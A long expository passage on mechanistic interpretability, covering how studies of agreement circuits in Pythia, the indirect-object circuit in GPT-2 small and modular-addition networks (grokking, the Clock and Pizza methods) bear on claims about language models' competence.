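In 2022 Lakretz and other colleagues gave nested sentences to transformers and again found failures on long inner dependencies. The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen objected that people and models faced different tests. The students in the Italian experiment began each of two sessions with 40 practice sentences and received feedback after every answer. The transformers received no instructions or examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, large models succeeded and outperformed the people. The benefit did not depend on the particular words or structures in the examples. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may not have done better than chance on the hardest sentences before they practised.

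*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) cites Lampinen's study as evidence that even Chinchilla, a large model from DeepMind, often fails at difficult grammatical tasks. That claim is compatible with Lampinen's conclusion, because the same model can fail without examples and succeed with them.

Firestone had made a general case for matching the conditions of comparison in 2020, mostly with examples from vision, and proposed three ways to do it:

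- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to an image can make a network mistake a cat for a dog while people see no difference. But people view the image through imperfect eyes. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the images briefly also tended to answer "dog".
- **Give people machine limits.** Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These networks must pick a label from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
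- **Adapt the task to each.** People recognize objects in small image patches until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks at first showed only a gradual decline, but they had been looking at patches selected for people. With patches selected for networks, their accuracy collapsed in the same way.

Comparing people and networks under fair conditions does not always remove the difference in their performance. Firestone describes nine image networks that learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find easy. The networks had been trained on this task, so unfamiliarity does not explain the failure well.

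Lampinen's examples gave the models something like the students' practice. The examples more plausibly showed the models what kind of text to continue than taught them the rule for nested agreement, since the choice of examples mattered little and a few sentences with other words and structures could hardly teach that rule. On this reading, the transformers' failures without examples were failures of performance. If the examples had instead taught the models a skill they lacked, success with them would be weak evidence of earlier competence.

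The same objection is weaker against the claim about the LSTM, because the evidence there included a reason for the failure. A critic would have to explain how examples could free a unit that is already storing another subject's number. The evidence about the transformers was only a set of wrong answers, which auxiliary factors could explain.

Later transformers also had trouble with deep nesting. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehension questions about 360 sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Without written-out reasoning, the models' accuracy fell from about 80% at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. Half of the sentences described unlikely events, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." From three levels onwards, the models did worse on these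 than on plausible sentences with the same structure, and by six levels the average gap exceeded nine percentage points. As the structure became harder to follow, the models apparently relied more on what usually happens.

Accuracy improved when the models could reason before answering, which suggests that having to answer at once was part of the problem. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. One question asked for "the consequence of the dog's involvement" in a sentence where the expected answer was "none", and a model could get this wrong even after analysing the sentence correctly. These models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so their scores do not show the limits of models in late 2026.

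### An agreement circuit in a transformer

A transformer's attention heads can look back at the subject directly, so the model doesn't need to preserve a stored value from one word to the next. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how this works in Pythia-1b, a small open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They searched for the circuit using prompts with a prepositional phrase, such as "The key to the cabinet".

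The circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones. The head carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb. The other eight neurons adjust the scores of singular and plural verbs there, and five of them shift the scores toward the incorrect form.

To measure sufficiency, Yao and colleagues ran the model on a sentence while giving the circuit the activity it has on the matching sentence with the opposite number. They then calculated

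sufficiency = (G₁ − G₂) / (G₁ − G₃)

where G is the average difference in log-probability between the verb that fits the original sentence and the one that fits its partner. G₁ comes from the original sentence, G₂ from the original with the circuit's activity swapped, and G₃ from the partner. On the discovery prompts these were 3.48, −2.29 and −3.48, so sufficiency was 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%. Swapping the activity of this tiny circuit had most of the effect of changing the subject itself. Necessity is the share of G₁ that disappears when the circuit's activity is set to its average.

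| Prompts | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used for discovery) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, as in "the keys that open the door" | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause, as in "the keys that the guard lost" | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |
| Prepositional phrase followed by an adverb | Not reported | 42% |

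The circuit carries over well to most constructions, and it also worked with nouns and verbs that were not used to find it. The exception is an adverb just before the verb, as in "The key to the cabinet probably". The model still handles these prompts easily, and its preference for the correct verb was 3.70, slightly stronger than on the discovery prompts. But swapping the circuit's activity no longer reversed that preference. The model's capacity for agreement therefore extends beyond the circuit, and other parts of the model must largely determine the verb form when an adverb intervenes. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons near the output are specific to predictions made directly after a noun phrase. They chose some of the circuit's parts by hand and do not present it as the complete mechanism.

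Lakretz and colleagues correctly predicted an error by the LSTM. In the adverb result, by contrast, the circuit in Pythia-1b failed while the model succeeded, so anyone who had used the circuit to predict the model's errors would have been wrong.

The mechanism also changed during training while the behaviour stayed much the same. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1b already got 99% of the test pairs right, and two heads in its last layer contributed most to this result. By step 18,000 a head in an earlier layer had become the most important, and it stayed so to the end, when accuracy was 95%. A circuit found at step 2,000 would have described the finished model poorly, and the change would have been hard to detect from test scores.

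Test scores can also fail to show what a model has learned. Michaelov and Arnett followed smaller Pythia models through training and separated the results by type of sentence. At first the models nearly always favored the more common verb form, such as "is" over "are". Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it, which raised their scores on simple sentences but lowered some scores on sentences with a mismatched attractor. Only later did they improve on all types. A researcher who searched for an agreement circuit in the middle phase, using only simple sentences, could have found a mechanism that copies the number of the previous word and mistaken it for one that makes the verb agree with its subject.

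### Other languages and other models

Models that handle several languages could have a separate mechanism for each or reuse the same one. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, tested 29 languages in models from five families. Each prompt named a verb, asked for its present tense and stopped after a pronoun, so the model had to give the verb the right ending. They used activation patching to score how much each attention head mattered in each language, then compared the scores across languages within the same model.

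The model used similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject, and the heads it used for other languages resembled these much less. English verbs change mainly in the third person singular ("she walks"), and in those cases the heads the model used for English were closer to the ones it used for the inflecting languages. When two inflecting languages shared an important head, that head also tended to attend to the same parts of the prompt in both.

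This is good evidence that models reuse parts of a mechanism when languages require the same operation, but it supports only a narrow claim about ability. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, and they say their results describe successful conjugation "rather than overall language competence". The prompts also read like grammar exercises, and the heads may matter less in ordinary sentences.

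Extending a finding to a different model raises a further problem because two models share no heads or neurons. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two models to have "the same" mechanism and proposes five ways their components can correspond. They may do the same job, form at the same stage of training, sit in similar places, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. Only doing the same job is necessary, but the others give more reason to expect a finding to carry over.

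Trott tried two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous word, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia model sizes. The heads formed at about the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions varied considerably. This was an easy test because the models shared a design and training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output.

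Yao and colleagues found a similar mixture among agreement heads in ten training runs of Pythia-410m. In each run, a small set of heads carried the subject's number. The leading head was different in every finished model, but it was always in the last third of the network's 24 layers. These results give some support to the claim that "Pythia models use a few late heads for agreement", but a claim about a particular head applies only to the model in which researchers found it.

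A prediction of failure may not carry over from one model to another, even when their mechanisms do the same job. The LSTM's number units and Pythia-1b's main agreement head both bring the subject's number to the verb, and both mechanisms are small. In the LSTM, the small size implies that the model can track only one long dependency at a time, because a unit has to hold its value until the verb arrives. An attention head has no such limit, since it does a new calculation at every position and could retrieve the number of "girl" at the inner verb and the number of "sons" at the outer verb. It could still fail by attending to the wrong noun. The tests with relative clauses do not settle whether it can handle both verbs, because they tested Pythia-1b only on the outer one.

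## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: narrow prompts and wider claims

The next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to perform it. The circuit has become one of the most studied in any language model. Other researchers have since tested it on altered prompts, much as Yao and colleagues did with the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b.

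GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates by filling in random names, places and objects. On 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They attributed this success to 26 attention heads that together carry out three steps:

1. Find every name in the text so far (John, Mary, John).
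2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

These steps depend only on names and repetition. If the model works this way, it should succeed on almost any sentence where one of two names appears twice, whether or not the sentence mentions stores or drinks.

### What each head does

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that change the final scores directly, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the start of the prompt. At each stage they used path patching, which replaces a head's output along one route through the model and leaves its other routes unchanged. The replacement values came from prompts with three different names and no obvious answer, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, David gave a drink to".

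They sorted the 26 heads into seven types. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "and", just after the first "John" | Records that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Uses the previous-token heads' record to locate the first "John" |
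| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Collects this information and turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises the score of that name |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Takes over if the name movers stop working |

The evidence for the name movers is good. On average they gave "Mary" 59% of their attention. Wang and colleagues also calculated what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. The position signal had the larger effect, so these heads mainly steer the name movers' attention away from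 that position.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly began to copy the name. A researcher who judged each head by its contribution when the model runs normally would have missed these backups. The purpose of the negative name movers is uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty for mistakes during training.

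To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. The logit difference was then 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. This figure depends on the feed-forward layers, which they left intact. The model can still do the task if almost any one of these layers is removed, but it fails if all of them after the first are removed.

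The 87% figure is also weak evidence that the list of heads is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about equally faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore ablated the same heads in the circuit and in the full model to test whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or were all of one type. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's scores 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the model's normal score. So the model must have some way of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

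### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

The three steps cannot produce an answer when both names occur twice, because removing every repeated name leaves none. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The algorithm correctly predicted which prompts would cause more errors, but it implies a higher error rate of about half, because with no names left it could only guess.

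This test covered only the full model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the isolated circuit. Their "double" prompts insert "Mary was happy" before the final sentence, and their "triple" prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench". They generated 200 prompts of each kind. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, without subtracting the ablated baseline used in the usual formula.

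| Prompts | Full model | Isolated circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Double ("Mary" twice) | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Triple ("Mary" three times) | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

For the double prompts, faithfulness is 2.722 / 2.118 = 1.285. The model's preference for the right name weakened with each extra "Mary", although it still chose correctly on about 89% of the double prompts. The circuit's preference barely weakened. On the triple prompts, the circuit's logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's, even though the algorithm it supposedly carries out cannot solve those prompts.

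The ablation itself produced this result. In the full model, the duplicate-token heads respond to both the second "John" and the second "Mary", so the S-inhibition heads receive conflicting signals about which name to suppress. The circuit contains only the routes that start from the second "John", because "John" was the only repeated name in the prompts that Wang and colleagues used to find it. Ablating every other route removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated, so the circuit suppresses "John" and answers "Mary".

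The effect is visible in individual heads. One S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but gives "John" more than twice as much as "Mary" in the isolated circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually still gets the answer right.

So the success of an isolated circuit is not evidence of the model's competence, because the ablation hid the second repetition and so settled which name was wrong. The original prompts could not have exposed this problem, since they contain no second repetition. A claim about what the model can do has to rest on the full model's answers, which the circuit may help to explain.

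Nainani and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the circuit matters beyond its original prompts. They searched for new circuits on the double and triple prompts, using the same method as Wang and colleagues, and found the same 26 heads. The double circuit needed 10 extra edges, which carry input from the second "Mary", and the triple circuit needed another 10 for the third. The original circuit's 110 edges therefore make up 92% of the double circuit's 120 and 85% of the triple circuit's 130. With the extra edges, the circuits no longer beat the model and recovered a little under 80% of its score. The search started from the original circuit and added routes to it, which makes overlap more likely, but Nainani and colleagues also measured the effect of every head in the model and found no important new ones.

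The finding about which heads the model uses therefore carried over to the new prompts, but the description of how they work did not. The heads detect and suppress repeated names, as Wang and colleagues said, but they don't remove every repeated name. The choice between two repeated names seems to depend partly on word order. One previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when Mary comes before John in the opening clause. The order of the names doesn't affect who receives the drink, so a full account of the mechanism would have to include this bias, which the three steps leave out.

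### Averages and single prompts

Even on the original kind of prompt, the 87% faithfulness is an average, and the circuit often fails to match the model on a particular sentence. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that the middle half of single-prompt scores spans up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can be close to 100% even if the circuit overshoots the model's performance on some prompts and undershoots it on the rest.

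The average score also depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure, as does ablating individual edges instead of whole heads. Ablating edges is arguably the fairer test, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, but it gave a median score well above 100%.

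In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) consider most of the variation between prompts harmless. They attribute the extreme scores to the small denominators described earlier. If the model scores "Mary" only 0.02 above the other name and the circuit scores it 2 above, faithfulness is 2 / 0.02 = 100, or 10,000%, although both give the same answer. The worst scores in their experiments did tend to come from prompts where the model's behaviour was weak. This explains the outliers convincingly, but whether it also explains the wide spread among ordinary prompts is less clear. Someone who wants to know what the model will do with a particular sentence still cannot rely on the average.

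### When a new wording needs a new circuit

Wu and colleagues worry much more about changes of wording. They extracted a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on three tasks that included indirect objects and subject–verb agreement. The circuits varied with the sentence template. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Because people can express the same task in endlessly many ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a complete circuit for it. They also tried models trained to use fewer connections, hoping these would use the same circuit for every template, but found no strong evidence that this helped.

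Two circuits with different edges might still perform the same function, so a more direct test is to run the circuit found for one wording on prompts with another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) did this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* for four tasks in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote several variants of each task, for example with three people instead of two or a passive sentence instead of an active one, and found a circuit for each variant. They then ran each circuit on another variant's prompts and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit found for those prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful by more than sampling noise could explain.

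| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching items to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Each circuit worked on the other's prompts in fewer than a third of the pairs. The box task gives the clearest example. A prompt lists which item is in which box and then asks about one item. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The two sets of questions used the same kinds of items and boxes and differed only in the item's place in the list.

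Nearly three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the totals are far from representative of what models do. Transfer in only one direction may mean that the two variants use different mechanisms that partly overlap, or that one mechanism contains the other. Handling three people, for instance, could require everything that handling two requires and something more. Only the seven pairs without any transfer are strong evidence of different mechanisms, and four of those involve indirect objects.

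In GPT-2 small, none of the seven indirect-object pairs transferred both ways. This is compatible with the heavy reuse that Nainani and colleagues found. In their results, the double and triple prompts engaged all 26 of the original heads, yet the original circuit was unfaithful on those prompts because it lacked 10 or 20 connections. Knowing which parts a model reuses is therefore not enough to predict how well a circuit made of those parts will match the model.

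### Counting mechanisms

A single circuit can explain a whole set of prompts even when the model does not handle them all in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks, addition and a box task. A circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task had only 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. They then searched for one circuit on a dataset of half sums and half box questions. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the specialized circuit, and 0.70 on the box task, where the specialized circuit scored 0.60.

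The mixed circuit was mostly the two specialized circuits put together. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. A researcher unaware of the mixing would have seen one highly faithful circuit and might have described it as a single mechanism. The same could happen within one task if the model processes some prompts differently and the researcher averages over all of them. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each prompt before searching for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since grouping cannot prove that the mechanisms differ.

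The opposite mistake is to find two circuits and infer two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different copying circuits for rare and common words, but the circuits worked for both. Repeating the search on words of the same frequency also produced different circuits. When a model has several routes to the same result, small accidents can determine which one the search finds. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these transformers used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six.

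Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the frequency of the words, whereas Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the sentences, the number of people and the kind of item. Both could easily be right, because a model may copy rare and common words in the same way and still process active and passive sentences differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test indirect objects or examine whether a component does different things at different positions in the text. The altered prompts of Nainani and colleagues caused trouble at the level of positions, because the result depended on which mention of which name the heads could read.

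How much two circuits seem to overlap also depends on what the researcher counts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models shared many attention heads when a fixed rule chose the ten most important heads in each. Much of this overlap disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally important heads at random. When they compared connections instead of heads, the overlap was low even without random tie-breaking.

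### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Saying that a circuit gives a model its ability to identify indirect objects implies that the circuit does something specific to this task. Some of its heads also have other uses. Researchers already knew that induction heads help the model continue repeated sequences. In the indirect-object circuit, these heads mainly point to the position of a name, so a head's role in one task is an unreliable guide to its role in another. A 2024 study of GPT-2 medium also found that the circuit for indirect objects shares 78% of its heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects, and took this as a sign that the two tasks share a method.

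Li and Subramani question that kind of reasoning, because the circuits they found overlapped even for unrelated tasks such as addition and school science. For circuits made up of whole heads and feed-forward layers, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. A shared component may therefore be one the model needs for nearly everything. Of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were feed-forward layers and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the beginning of the text, which is common in transformers and has little to do with any task.

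To look for components specific to one task, they took pairs of circuits and ablated only the components that one had and the other lacked. Ablating the components exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. Ablating those exclusive to the indirect-object circuit had little effect. The neuron-level circuits were usually specific to their tasks, but ablating the one for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged.

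The circuits Li and Subramani found depended heavily on which of two methods they used. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks averaged 0.56. It is therefore hard to treat such a circuit as a description of a particular ability.

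These results do not show that the 26 heads in GPT-2 small are not specific to indirect-object identification. Li and Subramani extracted their circuits automatically from newer and larger models, and feed-forward layers made up much of those circuits. Wang and colleagues left those layers out and identified heads by hand at particular positions in the sentence. But Wang and colleagues did not test how ablating their circuit affected unrelated tasks, and a claim about a specific ability would need that test.

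### What a comparison of many tasks adds

A study of ten tasks allows that kind of comparison from the start. Hanna and colleagues took up a distinction that the cognitive scientist Kyle Mahowald and others drew in 2024. Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar, word forms and basic word meanings. Functional linguistic competence means using language to achieve things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of situations and other people. In the human brain, a network of regions responds to language but not to arithmetic or computer code. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might work better with a similar division.

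"Competence" here covers a family of abilities, so no single circuit could reveal it. Hanna and colleagues, for example, class the indirect-object task as functional because a person who gives a drink away cannot also be the one who receives it. But the three steps that Wang and colleagues describe require no knowledge of giving, only the detection of a repeated name. If their description is even roughly right, success on this task is weak evidence that a model understands the situation. With five tasks on each side of the distinction, the conclusion depends less on whether any one of them measures what its designers intended.

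Comparison also makes low faithfulness scores easier to interpret. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues swapped between tasks came from five models and had a faithfulness of at least 0.85 on their own prompts. Formal circuits had a median of only 0.11 on other formal tasks, but this was higher than the medians for circuits swapped between formal and functional tasks, which were 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Functional circuits scored 0.14 on one another's tasks. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into the same group, and the separation was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

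The overlap in edges gave a much weaker result, with a median of 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 across the two groups. If Hanna and colleagues had compared only the edges for one grammar task and one reasoning task, they would have found little overlap and could have concluded that the model had a separate language system. Comparing the formal circuits with each other ruled this out, because they shared only slightly more edges.

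Comparing many tasks also helped identify parts of the model that are not specific to any one task. Every circuit included all the feed-forward layers, and leaving out the edges common to every circuit cut the circuits to half their size or less. Hanna and colleagues tested whether formal and functional circuits overlapped only because the functional tasks were in English. They added two tasks without English, sums written in symbols and the repetition of random tokens, and the overlap with the formal tasks was still about 0.09.

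The evidence for a shared formal competence remains modest. A typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task (median 0.11), so whatever mechanisms the tasks share are far from sufficient. In the published version of the study, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, "even if not all mechanisms are strictly necessary" for every task. Tasks within a narrower family may share more, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) found in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*.

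Even with more tasks, each of the ten circuits comes from one fairly uniform set of prompts. If a model uses different circuits for different wordings of the same task, as the results of Rai and colleagues suggest, some of the difference between the circuits for a grammar task and a reasoning task may come from the wording. Researchers could check this by writing several variants of all ten tasks and comparing how well circuits transfer within a task, between tasks of the same kind and across the formal–functional divide. A real difference in competence should make circuits transfer clearly less well across the divide than between two wordings of the same task.

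## Modular addition: a mechanism described for every possible input

Modular addition is addition that returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 13, and 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 50 + 80 gives 17 because 130 − 113 = 17.

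Addition modulo 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check a description of a network against what the network does on every one. They could not test every input to GPT-2, and when they slightly altered a sentence, they found connections missing from the published circuit. If any mechanism can support a claim about competence, one for modular addition should.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition. Their main network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and scores each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of all pairs (about 3,800) and kept the rest for testing.

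### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, but the steps between consecutive numbers are larger. On a circle with frequency k, the number n sits at kn/113 of a full turn. The main network uses five such circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add a and b, it does the following:

1. It converts a and b into angles on each circle and represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
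2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For each candidate answer c, it computes the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the angle of c. This cosine is 1 when the two angles match and lower otherwise.
4. It adds up the results from the five circles and gives the highest score to the candidate with the largest total.

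Take 50 + 80 on the circle with frequency 14. The number 50 sits at 700/113 of a turn, which is six full turns and 22/113 of another, or 70.1°. The number 80 sits at 103/113 of a turn, or 328.1°. The cosine and sine are 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80. Step 2 then gives

cosine: 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79

sine: 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, or 12/113 of a turn. The number 17 is at this point because 17 × 14 = 238, which is 12 more than two full turns of 113. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, since a full turn leads back to the same point.

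One circle would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbors. On this circle, 25 is at 11/113 of a turn, right next to 17, and scores almost as well. The other circles separate the two. The scores in the table weight all five circles equally, although the trained network gives some more weight than others.

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
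|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

The evidence for this description is unusually good. A formula made only of these five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores makes the network clearly worse, while removing everything else cuts the loss (a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer less probability) by 70%. The parts left out of the description were therefore mostly noise, whereas the circuits in GPT-2 usually recovered only part of the full model's performance.

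### Why test accuracy rose late

The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". Judging by the test scores, the network learned to add quite suddenly.

To see what happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier snapshots of the network and measured two things:

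- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores. It falls as the rotation mechanism becomes able to do the task alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are missing. It stays low if the network has memorized those answers, because memorized answers are spread over many frequencies.

During the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell and restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorizing. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while test loss hardly changed. The network was starting to use rotation even for pairs it had already memorized. Test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost its memorized answers. Until then, the memorizing components had interfered with the scores for new pairs. In the terms used for human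 errors, this interference was an auxiliary factor.

Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, caused the network to replace memorization with the rotation mechanism, even though memorization already worked on the training pairs. The rotation mechanism can produce the right answers with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never generalized. Barez and colleagues report that a 2023 theory of competition between the two solutions correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", further training on too few examples makes a network lose its ability to generalize. In "semi-grokking", the delayed rise in accuracy stops before reaching 100%.

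Restricted loss, however, kept falling during the final phase, so the mechanism was still improving while the interference disappeared. Interference was therefore not the only thing limiting the network's ability to add at pass 9,400. Nanda and colleagues also chose the five frequencies by studying the finished network, so someone watching during training would not have known which frequencies to keep. The two measures gave no general way to predict when the jump would come.

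### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks can add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add with a modulus of 59. They called the rotation method the Clock and reported that some networks used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from which pair of opposite "slices" contains the midpoint.

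This method breaks down when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10. The weakness also appears in the formulas for a candidate's score on one circle, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

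When a and b are nearly opposite each other on a circle, the extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero, so all candidates score about the same. This rarely matters with several circles, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing circles. When they left a Pizza network with only one, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a Clock network with three answered every pair correctly. With all their circles, both networks answered every pair correctly, so nobody could have told them apart by their answers.

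A network's design influenced which method it learned. Networks that could vary their attention freely tended to use the Clock, while those forced to attend equally to both numbers tended to use the Pizza. Many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict standard for circular structure, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

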